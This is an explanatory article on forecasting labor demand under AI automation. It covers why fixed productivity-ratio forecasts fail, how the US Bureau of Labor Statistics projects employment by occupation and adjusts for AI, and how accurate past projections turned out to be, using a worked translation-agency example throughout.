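# Forecasting labor demand under AI automation: why fixed productivity ratios fail and what can replace them

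## What a fixed-ratio forecast of jobs assumes

Labor demand is the amount of work, measured in workers or hours, that employers want to hire at given wages. Governments, companies and colleges forecast it because training a nurse or staffing a call center takes time, and they have to commit money before they know how many people they will need. A common method is to estimate how much an employer, industry or country will produce and divide that by how much one worker produces. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make this method less reliable, because software that drafts text or answers customers can change what one worker produces within a few years. It may also change how much customers buy and which tasks workers do.

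### Output per worker, and what counts as a job

The productivity ratio is output per worker, such as the number of words a translator translates in a year. Statisticians often divide by hours instead. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handbook *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines labor productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. The two measures usually move together, but if a firm switches to a four-day week, output per worker may fall by a fifth while output per hour stays the same. BLS also counts jobs rather than people in its productivity figures, so a person with two jobs appears twice, which matters when comparing those figures with a headcount.

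Forecasts of jobs are usually made by occupation, a term that is easy to confuse with "job" and "task". The standard definitions come from the International Labour Organization's revised classification of occupations (ILO, 2007), which defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. A translator's tasks may include drafting a text, looking up technical terms, correcting a colleague's draft and answering a client's questions. Together these tasks make up one job, and all the jobs like it, in every firm, make up the occupation. Machines can take over several of an occupation's tasks without reducing the number of jobs, which is what forecasters count.

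### The identity

Behind the method stands one line of arithmetic:

jobs = output / output per worker

This is an identity, meaning that it is true by definition. Output per worker is output divided by jobs, so dividing output by it has to give back the number of jobs. The same relation holds, roughly, for growth rates:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

Official figures fit this arithmetic, with hours in place of jobs. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 5.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and hours worked grew at 0.5 percent, so productivity grew at 4.9 percent. The economist Dean Baker instead adds the growth rates of employment and productivity to get output growth. If employment grows 0.3 percent a year and productivity 1.6 percent, the economy grows about 1.9 percent.

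Subtracting productivity growth from output growth gives a good estimate of job growth when the rates are small, but not when they are large. If output doubles while output per worker rises by half, subtraction gives job growth of 50 percent. The exact answer is 33 percent, because 2 divided by 1.5 is 1.33. Division is therefore the better method for anyone who expects AI to change productivity a lot.

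### A translation agency

Suppose a translation agency delivers 25 million words a year with 50 full-time translators, or 500,000 words each. Its managers expect orders to reach 30 million words a year in five years and want to know how many translators they will need.

A fixed-ratio forecast divides expected output by today's productivity ratio, so 30 million words at 500,000 words per translator requires 60 translators. A trend forecast does the same calculation after extending the ratio at its past growth rate. Suppose the agency's translators have been getting 2 percent faster each year. That is an ordinary pace; BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that increase across US nonfarm businesses in the year to the third quarter of 2026. After five years of 2 percent growth, each translator delivers about 552,000 words, and the agency needs about 54 translators.

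| | Today | In five years, fixed ratio | In five years, 2 percent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words a year | 25 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| Words per translator | 500,000 | 500,000 | about 552,000 |
| Translators | 50 | 60 | about 54 |

Using growth rates gives the same result. Orders grow 3.7 percent a year, from 25 to 30 million words. Productivity grows 2 percent a year, so the staff grows about 1.7 percent a year, from 50 to 54.

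The labor economist Richard Freeman used a decomposition that accounts for the six missing translators. His version, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient "Manpower Requirements" Model, 1960-1970* (1979), uses a slightly different ratio, the share of each industry's workers in a given occupation, but the same algebra applies. Today the agency employs 2 translators per million words, so at that rate the 5 million extra words require 10 more people. Faster work on the original 25 million words reduces the number needed by 4.7, and faster work on the extra words reduces it by another 0.9. The net increase is 4.4 people, close to the trend forecast. A fixed-ratio forecast includes only the first term, the 10 extra people, so it is exactly right only when the ratio does not change or when several changes happen to cancel.

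### From the identity to a forecast

Suppose that five years later the agency delivers 36 million words with 45 translators. That is 800,000 words each, and 36 million divided by 800,000 is 45, so the identity holds even though both forecasts were wrong. It would have held for any other outcome too, so nobody can test it against events. Freeman writes that the equation is an identity in the year that supplies the ratio and "becomes a model" once someone applies that ratio to another year. To do that, the planner has to assume that the ratio will stay constant or keep to its trend, that output does not depend on the ratio, and that the work itself will stay the same.

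**The ratio of labor to output stays constant or keeps its trend.** A house painter who needs a day per room can quote ten days for ten rooms, and that estimate holds until the painter buys a spray gun. BLS lists new technology, better skills, better management, larger scale and more equipment among the things that raise output per hour. Higher wages can raise it too. If translators' pay rises and the price of software does not, a translation agency has a reason to buy software and translate more words with fewer people. A fixed-ratio forecast doesn't let employers adjust to wage changes, which Freeman considered the method's main flaw from the standpoint of economic theory.

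Extending a trend helps only if the future resembles the years behind the trend. The official US projections assume it will, and BLS warns that its methods "are not designed for extremely rapid structural change". A small error in the assumed rate of productivity growth can reverse the forecast. If the agency's translators get 4 percent faster each year instead of 2 percent, they deliver about 608,000 words each after five years, and 49 of them can handle 30 million words. At 2 percent the agency should be hiring, but at 4 percent it can let one person retire without a replacement. It needs the same number of translators as now if their productivity grows at 3.7 percent a year, the growth rate of orders.

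**The forecast assumes that output does not depend on the ratio.** When each photograph cost money to print, a family might bring two rolls of film back from a holiday. Phones made pictures free, and people now take hundreds. A forecast of the number of pictures that ignored their cost would have been far too low. The agency's estimate of 30 million words has the same problem, because it is a guess about orders at roughly today's prices. If its translators doubled their speed, the agency could charge less, and a client who now pays only for a translation of the contract might send the user manual too.

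The early planners had a reason to leave this out. The method grew out of the Mediterranean Regional Project, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, started in the early 1960s for Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia. *Manpower Forecasting and Modelling Replacement Demand* (Willems, 1996) gives the project's best-known formula for an industry's labor demand as production divided by average productivity. Production was a target. Governments chose how fast they wanted the economy to grow over the next fifteen years and worked back to the number of graduates that growth would require. Herbert Parnes, who described the procedure for the OECD, called the idea of manpower requirements "more a technological than an economic one". That is a fair position for a planner with a target, but it suits a forecaster much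 less, because customers don't buy to meet a target.

If this assumption fails together with the one about the ratio, the two errors can cancel. If translators reach a million words each, the agency needs 30 of them for its 30 million words, half the fixed-ratio forecast. If lower prices also double the orders to 60 million words, it needs 60, and the fixed-ratio forecast is exactly right even though both of its inputs were half their true values. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole economy. If AI raised productivity growth equally in every industry, BLS would project higher output and productivity but the same number of jobs. That result depends on a further BLS assumption, that the economy will be at full employment in the final year.

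A fixed-ratio forecast assumes that the work itself stays the same. Suppose a hotel lets its guests check in by phone, and its receptionists, who used to hand out keys, now spend the day on lost bookings and complaints. The number of guests per receptionist may be the same as before, but the job has changed, and the hotel may want to hire a different sort of person.

The agency's figure of 500,000 words per translator currently counts words that a person drafted and checked. If software does the drafting, the same figure will count words that a person only checked, so putting the two on one trend line compares different activities. The ratio can also hide change. If software took the routine manuals and translators kept the slower legal and advertising texts, the average could stay near 500,000 even though half the tasks in the job had disappeared. Translators might also take on new tasks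 that produce no words, such as maintaining the glossaries that the software uses. The ILO defines an occupation by its main tasks, so after enough of these changes the agency would employ people whom a statistician would no longer class as translators. BLS expects such shifts to be gradual, because employers need time to work out how to fit new technology into their business, and notes that an occupation's mix of tasks can change even when demand for the occupation does not.

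### Why planners use the method anyway, and who relies on it

The method needs only one year's figures to calculate a ratio, so it can be very detailed. The table that Freeman used covered 286 occupations in 142 industries, or about 40,000 separate shares. A model that let employers substitute one kind of worker for another would need an estimate of how readily they do so for each pair, and Freeman judged that such models could handle only a few kinds of labor at once. The fixed-ratio method is crude, but it appeals to people who want a forecast for a particular occupation, such as dental assistants.

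A fixed ratio is also easy to explain to whoever holds the budget. In an advice column for personnel managers, *Dear Workforce How Do I Quantitatively Measure the Size of Our Workforce*, Sullivan (2004) recommends getting the finance office to accept the idea of a fixed ratio before arguing about any particular headcount.

When change is slow, the method works tolerably well. Freeman applied the 1960 shares to 1970 industry employment and found that they accounted for much of the change in employment across 254 occupations, though with sizeable errors. Employers did respond to wages in that decade, but the spread of employment growth across occupations was three times the spread of wage growth, and the growth and decline of whole industries far outweighed the other influences. Freeman concluded that the method may work well in some periods and badly in others, depending on which forces are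 large.

A short horizon helps for the same reason. One year ahead, the agency's fixed-ratio forecast is 52 translators and its trend forecast is 51, so a single resignation would make up the difference. The gap reaches nearly six translators only in the fifth year. According to *Developing Staffing Plans*, the Washington Office of Financial Management's personnel guidance for state agencies, forecasts are most accurate one to three years out.

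Employers use the ratio constantly, and often their software applies it for them. In NICE's *Staffing Requirement Calculations*, a help page for call-center managers, 10,000 customer contacts need 100 staff and 15,000 need 150, a fixed ratio of 100 contacts per person. Oracle's planning software lets managers enter the productivity change they expect. In the example in Oracle's *Factoring Productivity Changes into Demand FTE* (FTE means full-time equivalent), a company with 50 operators expects twice as many calls. The manager enters 5 percent for a new answering system, so the company needs 95 operators instead of the 100 a fixed ratio would give. Textbook advice is similar. Mayo (2015), in *Strategic workforce planning*, advises companies to use productivity ratios to convert the units they must deliver into the number of people they need.

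Training providers and their students mostly encounter the method through official projections. BLS names students, parents and career counselors among the users of its figures, along with state agencies whose own projections guide education and training funding. Schools and colleges adjust slowly, so they need long-range forecasts, but forecasts get worse the further ahead they go. Willems calls this the paradox in manpower planning. By the 1980s, partly because of criticisms like this one, several countries had stopped using the forecasts to plan the education system and instead published them as information for people choosing a career.

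Governments have kept using fixed-ratio forecasts. An OECD review of occupational projections covers the United States, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A recent plan for England's National Health Service (NHS) shows how much the productivity assumption can matter. The National Audit Office's *Improvements needed in NHS England's modelling for the Long-Term Workforce Plan* pointed out that the plan assumed productivity growth above the historical average. In the Nuffield Trust's *Ambitious goals in NHS workforce plan must match reality* (2024), Billy Palmer estimated that this assumption made a difference of around 200,000 staff by 2036/37, and he thought it overly optimistic. A new ten-year plan should appear early in 2027, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026). The Strategy Unit (2025), a health analysis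 group, concluded that past trends alone cannot settle how fast NHS productivity will grow, with AI among the technologies the government is betting on. It instead used structured interviews with experts to estimate the rate.

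## How the US government projects employment by occupation

Every year, BLS projects employment ten years ahead for 832 occupations in 292 industries. The translation agency in the previous section started from its expected orders, but BLS starts from the number of people it expects to be available to work and reaches occupations such as translator only in the last of six steps. According to its handbook, the basic method has hardly changed since the late 1970s. Most of the figures below come from the 2024–34 projections, for which BLS has published the most detail. The newest projections, for 2025–35, came out in August 2026.

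### From the population to each industry's output

BLS first projects the labor force, everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It multiplies the Census Bureau's population projection for each age, sex, race and ethnicity group by the group's participation rate, the share of the group that is in the labor force. To project a rate, analysts smooth its past values, convert them to log odds (the logarithm of the share in the labor force divided by the share outside it), extend those along a straight line and convert the result back. The conversion keeps the projected rate below 100 percent, which a straight line through the rates themselves could eventually pass. BLS's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025) projects a population aged 16 and over of 283.9 million in 2034 and a participation rate of 61.1 percent, which gives a labor force of 173.5 million, 5.4 million more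 than in 2024.

In the second step, BLS projects the aggregate economy. It enters its labor force projection into a model of the US economy licensed from the data company S&P Global Market Intelligence. BLS also sets the model's growth rate for output per hour, which is 1.7 percent a year for 2024–34, the same as in the previous decade. The model then calculates gross domestic product (GDP) and its main components, such as consumer spending, investment and exports.

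The third step, final demand, divides those totals among products. BLS projects consumer spending on each product from its past relationship with consumers' income, the product's price, and consumers' habits or existing stock of the product. Projected purchases can therefore respond to prices, unlike in a fixed-ratio forecast, but only as they have in the past. BLS also splits what the customer pays among the industries that earn it. If a shop buys a sweater for $10 and sells it for $20, BLS counts $10 as textile output and $10 as retail output. Otherwise the projections would put too many jobs in mills and too few in shops.

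In the fourth step BLS works out industry output. People buy cars, but carmakers buy steel and steel mills buy coal. If a dollar of cars takes 20 cents of steel and a dollar of steel takes 10 cents of coal, $100 of cars needs $20 of steel and $2 of coal. Hundreds of industries buy from one another in this way, so BLS does the whole sum at once with matrices:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e lists final purchases by product, B lists the inputs each industry uses per dollar of its output, D shows which industries make each product, and I is the identity matrix. The result, g, is the output of every industry, including the steel used in cars and the coal used to make that steel.

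### Wages, output and a time trend

The fifth step is industry employment. A fixed-ratio forecaster would now divide each industry's output by today's output per worker. BLS instead estimates an equation from each industry's past. As BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes it, hours worked depend on the industry's output, its wage rate relative to the price of its output, and time. A simplified version in growth rates looks like this:

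growth in hours ≈ a × growth in output − b × growth in (wage / output price) − c

The numbers a and b measure how strongly hours have responded to output and to relative wages. The technology term, c, is the yearly fall in hours that occurs regardless of output and wages.

Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5 and c is 1.5 percent a year for the translation agency, and translators' pay rises 1 percent a year faster than the price of a translation. Orders grow 3.7 percent a year, so hours grow by about 3.7 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.7 percent a year. After five years the agency needs 54 translators, as in the trend forecast. If pay rises 3 percent a year faster than prices, the agency has more reason to buy software and needs only 52. If pay and prices rise at the same rate, it needs 56. A fixed-ratio forecast would give 60 in all three cases.

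Technology enters the equation only through c, which BLS estimates from past years. If the agency bought software last month that doubled its translators' speed, c would still be 1.5 percent.

Analysts can correct for this by hand. They convert hours into jobs using a separate projection of the average working week, and add self-employed people by extending their past share of each industry. Then they calculate the productivity growth implied by projected output and hours, and compare it with the industry's history. Where they expect technology or another factor to change the historical pattern, they adjust the employment figure. BLS therefore calculates each industry's productivity ratio at the end, as a check, whereas a fixed-ratio forecast starts with one. The industry figures must also agree with total employment from the model of the whole economy.

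### Dividing an industry's jobs among occupations

In the last step, BLS projects employment by occupation using staffing patterns, which are the shares of an industry's jobs that each occupation holds. Freeman tested the same ratios on data from the 1960s. BLS takes the current shares from a survey of employers and projects how they will change.

Suppose BLS projects that an industry with 1,000 workers, 100 of them clerks, will grow by 5 percent. If clerks keep their 10 percent share, there will be 105 of them. If analysts expect new software to cut the share to 9 percent, there will be 94.5, fewer than today even though the industry grows. The shares have to add up to 100 percent, so the cut also raises the projection for all other occupations from 945 jobs to 955.5. An analyst who thought the software would shrink the industry's whole workforce would have to change the fifth step too.

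The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) recognizes five kinds of change that can alter an occupation's share of employment in an industry. For the 2024–34 projections, BLS published a table that lists its adjustments by occupation and industry and gives the reason for each, but not the size.

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | What the industry produces | Movie theaters sell more food and drink, so food service managers gain share |
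| Sourcing | Who employs the people doing a task | Companies contract out human resources work, so human resources specialists gain share in consulting firms |
| Productivity | How an occupation produces its output | AI tools help technical writers produce documentation faster, so they lose share |
| Occupational substitution | Which occupation does a task | Dental hygienists take over some of dentists' tasks, so dentists lose share in state and local government |
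| Capital/labor substitution | Whether a person or a machine does a task | Students use AI tutors, so human tutors lose share in private instruction companies |

BLS analysts can combine factors that push an occupation's share of jobs in opposite directions. For example, they project that personal financial advisors will make up a larger share of jobs in banks and investment firms because an aging population wants more advice, but they make the increase smaller because some people will use automated "robo-advisors" instead.

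The BLS method is therefore a trend forecast that analysts adjust by hand, and AI affects the results for some occupations, including translators. In *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, Rieley and Colato (2026) write that better AI translation has made interpreters and translators more productive and reduced demand for them. BLS still projects their employment to grow from 75,300 to 76,600 over the ten years. This 1.7 percent increase is about half the average for all occupations. At that rate, the agency's 50 translators would become 51 in ten years, while its own trend forecast reached 54 in five.

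A student thinking of becoming a translator also needs to know how many existing jobs will open up as workers leave. BLS estimates these openings separately, using one statistical model for workers who leave the labor force and another for those who move to a different occupation. In most occupations, these departures create many more openings than growth does, so employers keep hiring even in shrinking occupations.

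### Why AI cannot change the total

BLS assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. By this it means that unemployment will be at the level economists think the economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. An article in which BLS explains the assumption includes one of its formulas for the labor available at full employment:

labor = average weekly hours × (1 − unemployment rate) × participation rate × population

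BLS assumes an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent in 2034. With the population and participation rate from the first step, that gives 283.9 million × 0.611 × 0.959, or about 166 million employed people. (BLS's headline total of 175.2 million counts jobs, not people.) Output per worker isn't in the formula, so a change in productivity cannot change the projected number of employed people.

Suppose AI raised growth in output per hour from 1.7 to 3 percent a year in every industry. By 2034 the economy would produce about 14 percent more than in the published projection, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics would project the same number of jobs in every occupation.

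The projections also cannot show AI reducing total employment unless BLS assumes lower labor force participation or higher unemployment at the start. BLS fixes total employment before it projects employment by industry, so if AI lets insurance companies manage with fewer people, the projections must show other industries employing more. BLS accepts that new technology can permanently raise the unemployment rate that counts as full employment, but its assumed rate for 2034 is almost the same as the 4.0 percent rate in 2024.

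BLS projected that total employment would grow 3.1 percent in 2024–34, after growing 13.0 percent in the previous decade. Rieley and Colato attribute much of the slowdown to an aging population and slower population growth, so the slow growth in total jobs should not be read as a forecast about AI.

The assumption is meant to keep booms and recessions out of a ten-year projection, since nobody can predict where in the business cycle the final year will fall. The base year can still distort the results. In the 2010–20 round, BLS projected that construction and extraction occupations and computer and mathematical occupations would both grow by 2.0 percent a year. But construction and extraction employment in 2010 was 24 percent below its 2006 level, and the projection for 2020 was still 7 percent below it. The projected growth in those jobs was a recovery from the recession, while computer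 jobs had grown through it.

### How AI enters the projections

BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, which now refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", describes two ways a new technology can affect the projections. It can reduce the number of people an industry needs for a given output, or it can change the industry's staffing pattern. The finished projections combine every influence on employment, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of AI.

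Analysts have to judge how much a technology will affect employment before the data show it. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives two earlier examples. In the early 2000s, when digital cameras were about to replace film, BLS projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, although the data didn't yet show a decline. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving trucks to replace drivers, but BLS did not adjust its projections because it thought regulation and public safety concerns would slow the technology. Employment of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

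BLS was right not to adjust its projection for truck drivers. It also correctly projected that film processing employment would shrink, but its adjustment was much too small, even though a clear replacement was already on sale. Employment fell from 86,300 to 28,800, or about 67 percent, nearly three times the projected fall.

BLS treats AI the same way. According to *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster by BLS projections staff, the staff chose which occupations to study using published AI exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. They then looked for evidence that AI would make workers more productive, replace them or increase demand for them, and incorporated their findings conservatively into the projections. Machovec and colleagues applied this approach to occupations in the 2023–33 round, using what BLS knew in June 2024.

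| Occupation | BLS's reasoning about AI | Projected change, 2023–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | AI speeds up coding, but demand for software is strong and AI systems need developers | +17.9% |
| Personal financial advisors | Robo-advisors compete for younger clients, but older clients with complex finances prefer people | +17.1% |
| Lawyers | AI saves time on documents, but lawyers still have to check its work and advise clients | +5.2% |
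| All occupations | | +4.0% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | AI can do much of their research and document review | +1.2% |
| Credit analysts | AI can combine financial data into a credit rating, the core of the job | −3.9% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | AI can estimate payouts from photographs of damage | −4.4% |

The reasoning about software developers is the most open to doubt. Machovec and colleagues note that AI could make software cheaper and so increase demand for it, a link between productivity and output that fixed-ratio forecasts ignore, but they don't estimate the size of the increase. They set aside the possibility that productivity will grow faster than demand because there is "no clear evidence" for it, though there was no clear evidence against it either. BLS keeps the historical pattern until evidence justifies a change, so when evidence is missing,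 it projects more growth for an occupation that has grown fast in the past.

BLS defends its caution by pointing out that job losses from new technology have usually taken longer than technologists expected.

In the next round, BLS lowered its projected growth for paralegals from 1.2 percent in 2023–33 to 0.2 percent in 2024–34, and raised its projected loss among claims adjusters from 4.4 to 5.1 percent. But it also lowered its projection for all occupations from 4.0 to 3.1 percent, so the gap between each of these two occupations and the average barely changed. The projection for personal financial advisors changed much more, from 17.1 to 9.6 percent growth, although BLS still expected robo-advisors to have only a mild effect on their employment.

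### The 2025–35 projections and their limits

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the economy would add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 3.5 percent. Office and administrative support occupations would lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, the fastest decline of any major group. BLS attributes part of that decline to automation, including AI. Computer and mathematical occupations would grow by 7.3 percent and healthcare support by 13.3 percent. BLS also expects AI to create demand, and projects that the industry that includes data centers will grow by 25.1 percent, adding 120,400 jobs.

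The figure for computer and mathematical occupations is a large revision from a year earlier, when BLS projected growth of 10.1 percent for the group. The group has moved from second fastest-growing to fifth. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a factsheet from August 2026, lists computer and mathematical jobs, legal services, business administration, and arts and media among the areas where the AI-related changes are concentrated. It doesn't give the share of the revision that AI explains. BLS also introduced categories of AI exposure for every occupation that month, but it doesn't treat them as forecasts of job growth or loss.

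The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns in the technical note to its 2025–35 projections that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results", because they extend relationships from historical data. To adjust its employment projections for faster progress in AI, BLS would need to know how productivity gains differ between industries, such as whether AI will speed up law firms more than hospitals. It says it has no data on that and calls any such adjustment highly speculative.

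There is good reason not to publish a single adjusted figure as if it were reliable, but assuming that AI will follow the historical pattern is also a guess, and the projection for each occupation depends on it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the projected changes rather than the exact numbers. It regularly evaluates its past projections and publishes new ones every year, so a career counselor can switch to the latest figures. But a student who started a four-year computing degree in September 2025 chose it when BLS was projecting 10.1 percent growth for the field, and eleven months later the projection was 7.3 percent.

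## How past projections compared with what happened

BLS's first numerical projections of employment by occupation covered 1960 to 1970, so researchers can backtest more than half a century of projections by comparing them with what happened. A fair backtest uses several measures, because a projection can do well on one and badly on another. It also has to allow for recessions and other events that change employment for reasons unrelated to technology.

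### How to score a forecast

Suppose that ten years ago the translation agency had 80 staff: 40 translators, 16 project managers who dealt with clients, and 24 layout workers who fitted the finished text onto the page. Management forecast that the agency would need 100 people today, and it now employs exactly 100.

| | Ten years ago | Forecast for today | Today | Direction | Percentage error | Error in share of staff | Error if shares had stayed the same |
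|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 40 | 48 | 50 | right | 4% | 2 points | 0 points |
| Project managers | 16 | 23 | 30 | right | 23% | 7 points | 10 points |
| Layout workers | 24 | 29 | 20 | wrong | 45% | 9 points | 10 points |
| All staff | 80 | 100 | 100 | 2 of 3 right | 24% on average | 18 points | 20 points |

The managers' forecast of the total was exactly right, but they expected the layout team to grow and it shrank.

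The simplest and crudest measure of a projection's accuracy is whether it got the direction of change right. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, gives the example of an occupation of 100,000 people that was projected to grow to 105,000 but shrank to 95,000. The direction was wrong, yet the projected level was only 10.5 percent too high. A forecast of 5 percent growth for an occupation that then doubles gets the direction right but is too far off to be useful.

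Percentage error is the gap between forecast and actual employment, divided by actual employment. The agency's average error is 24 percent, but it gives the error for 20 layout workers as much weight as the error for 50 translators. Weighting each error by the number of workers lowers the average to 18 percent.

The next measure ignores the total and looks at the mix of jobs. It takes each occupation's forecast share of employment, subtracts the actual share, and adds up the differences without regard to sign. For the agency that gives 2 + 7 + 9 = 18 percentage points. Some researchers halve the sum and call the result a dissimilarity index:

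D = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |forecast share − actual share|

The agency's index is 9 percent, meaning nine of every 100 forecast jobs would have to move to another occupation to match the actual mix.

Forecasters judge an 18-point error by comparing it with the error of a naive model, which BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* defines as any model that is simple to estimate. BLS's naive model for occupations assumes that each one keeps its share of total employment. If the agency's managers had assumed the same, they would have been wrong by 20 points, so their knowledge of the business reduced the error by only two points.

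Measuring shares also keeps a recession from distorting the comparison. Suppose a downturn last year had cut every team by a fifth, to 40 translators, 24 project managers and 16 layout workers. The percentage error would rise from 4 to 20 percent for translators and from 45 to 81 percent for layout workers. For project managers it would fall from 23 to 4 percent, making a poor forecast look good. The share error would still be 18 points, because the mix of staff would be the same.

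### The BLS record

The most recent backtest, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* of April 2026, covers the 2014–24 projections. BLS had projected average growth of 6.5 percent, but actual growth was 12.9 percent. The table compares this round with three earlier ones. For 1988–2000, the growth figures come from Alpert and Auyer's *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (2003), and the share errors come from an outside evaluation, Stekler and Thomas's *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (2005). Stekler and Thomas used the dissimilarity index, so doubling their figures puts them on the same scale as the others.

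| Period | Projected growth | Actual growth | BLS share error | Share error of naive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 15.3% | 21.7% | 15.3 points | 16.9 points |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 points | 15.8 points |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 points | 17.8 points |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 points | 21.1 points |

BLS projections beat the naive model every time, but their error was only 4 to 9 percent lower. In 2014–24, BLS came closer for 475 detailed occupations and the naive model came closer for 345. BLS improved most on the naive model for office staff, production workers, and doctors, nurses and other health practitioners. For healthcare support workers, BLS would have done much better to hold their share of employment constant.

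For 2014–24, BLS got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups, only slightly better than if it had assumed that every group would grow. Most groups grow when total employment grows, and only four of the 22 major groups shrank, so projecting growth for all of them would have been right 82 percent of the time. For 2008–18, BLS also checked whether it had correctly identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole. It had done so 52 percent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

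The BLS projections for 1988–2000 had a mixed record of identifying the fastest-growing occupations. Only six of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest were among the actual top 20. Stekler and Thomas also divided all 338 occupations into fifths by growth rate. Of the 67 that BLS put in the fastest-growing fifth, 32 were actually in that fifth and six were in the slowest-growing fifth.

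The average percentage error across those 338 occupations was 23.2 percent. About a third of the projections came within 10 percent of the actual figure, and these covered nearly half of the workers. Another 22 projections missed by 60 percent or more, mostly for small occupations.

BLS projected that 39 of the occupations would grow by more than 30 percent, and 107 did. It projected that 67 would shrink or stand still, and 106 did. Some of this caution is sensible, because a forecaster who knows that one of two occupations will boom and the other will shrink, but can't tell which, should project moderate growth for both. However, BLS also leaned toward growth. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) found that 117 of the 348 occupations it checked shrank between 1984 and 1995, and that BLS had projected a decline for only 37 of those. Rosenthal, who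 ran the BLS projections office, wrote that there had seemed to be "a reluctance to project employment declines". In the 1996–2006 round, BLS projected declines for 125 occupations.

Rosenthal's main finding was that the projections had not become more accurate since the 1960s, even though BLS had replaced census data with its own survey of employers and built more elaborate models. The average error for detailed occupations was 20.8 percent for 1960–75, 22.4 percent for 1970–80, 21.1 percent for 1980–90 and 24.0 percent for 1984–95. The slight rise probably doesn't mean much, because the later rounds cover many more small occupations, which are harder to project. But the error for the largest occupations didn't improve either. It was 11.2 percent in the first round and 12.2 percent in the last.

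Some projections were accurate only because their errors happened to offset each other. In 1989 BLS projected the labor force of 2000 to within 0.2 million people, out of 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas found that the Census Bureau had underestimated the population and BLS had overestimated the share of people who would work or look for work. With the right population, BLS's participation rates would have given a labor force 3.8 million too large.

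### Where the errors came from

The business cycle explains most of the errors in total growth. BLS made the 2008–18 projections during a recession, while employment was still falling, and attributes the shortfall in growth to the unusually slow recovery. Employment grew more than projected in 2014–24 because the economy was still recovering from that recession at the start and grew strongly after the pandemic. For 2012–22, BLS points to a labor force that grew faster than projected and to low unemployment in 2022. It didn't evaluate the 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted employment in the final year. Comparing shares of employment removes much of this effect, but not all. *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?* (Bishop and Carter 1991) points out that recessions cut blue-collar employment more than white-collar employment.

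Some of the measured errors in past projections come from changes in how occupations are classified. The US government revised its list of occupations in 2010 and 2018. When a revision splits one occupation into two, the old projection has no exact counterpart to be compared with. BLS dropped such occupations from its 2012–22 evaluation, but kept them in the 2014–24 evaluation by mapping the old list to the new one. The share errors for the two rounds are therefore not strictly comparable, and the increase between them may not mean that the projections got worse. Earlier changes were more disruptive, and Rosenthal could evaluate only 132 of the 687 occupations that BLS had projected for 1980–90. For that decade, BLS projected 22 percent growth for sales workers, and the count rose 56 percent. Much of the gap came from cashiers, stock clerks and self-employed salespeople, whose definitions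 had all changed.

The remaining errors are in industry employment or in staffing patterns, the mix of occupations within each industry. Alpert and Auyer separated the two by redoing the projection twice. They first used the projected staffing patterns with each industry's actual employment, so any error had to come from the staffing patterns. Then they used the actual staffing patterns with the projected industry employment.

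After the imaginary recession, the agency's layout team has 16 people against a forecast of 29, an error of 81 percent. If the managers had known that total staff would be 80 but had kept their forecast shares, they would have expected about 23 layout workers, an error of 45 percent. If they had known the right shares but still expected 100 staff, they would have forecast 20, an error of 25 percent. Most of the error came from misjudging layout's share of the staff.

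Staffing patterns were also the larger problem in BLS's 1988–2000 projections, where they were the main source of error for 54 percent of occupations. Industry employment was the main source for 21 percent, and the two mattered about equally for the rest. BLS projected slow growth for service station attendants, for example, but their number fell as drivers began pumping their own gas. The projection was 137 percent too high, and almost all of that error was in the staffing pattern. For aerospace engineers, the error came mainly from industry employment. BLS expected employment in aerospace manufacturing to grow slightly, but it shrank by about 3.9 percent a year.

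An industry forecast can fail even when planners have a sensible ratio, as happened in education. BLS had long projected the number of schoolteachers from the number of pupils per teacher. In 1988 the Census Bureau expected the number of children of elementary school age to grow by 2 million by 2000, but it grew by 4.4 million. Employment in education grew 3.2 percent a year instead of the projected 1.2 percent. For college faculty, BLS projected a 14 percent fall between 1984 and 1995 because the college-age population was shrinking. But colleges enrolled more older students and a larger share of young people, and the number of faculty rose 12 percent.

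BLS overestimated growth in the number of physicians mainly because it got the staffing ratio wrong. It projected growth of 27.8 percent between 1988 and 2000, but the number grew 10.4 percent. BLS had expected doctors to join larger group practices with more support staff and to hand routine work to cheaper workers, but it underestimated how far this would go. The number of occupational therapists grew 121 percent instead of the projected 49 percent, and the number of medical records technicians grew 103 percent instead of 60 percent. If BLS had known the staffing patterns of 2000, its projection for physicians would have been about 1 percent off.

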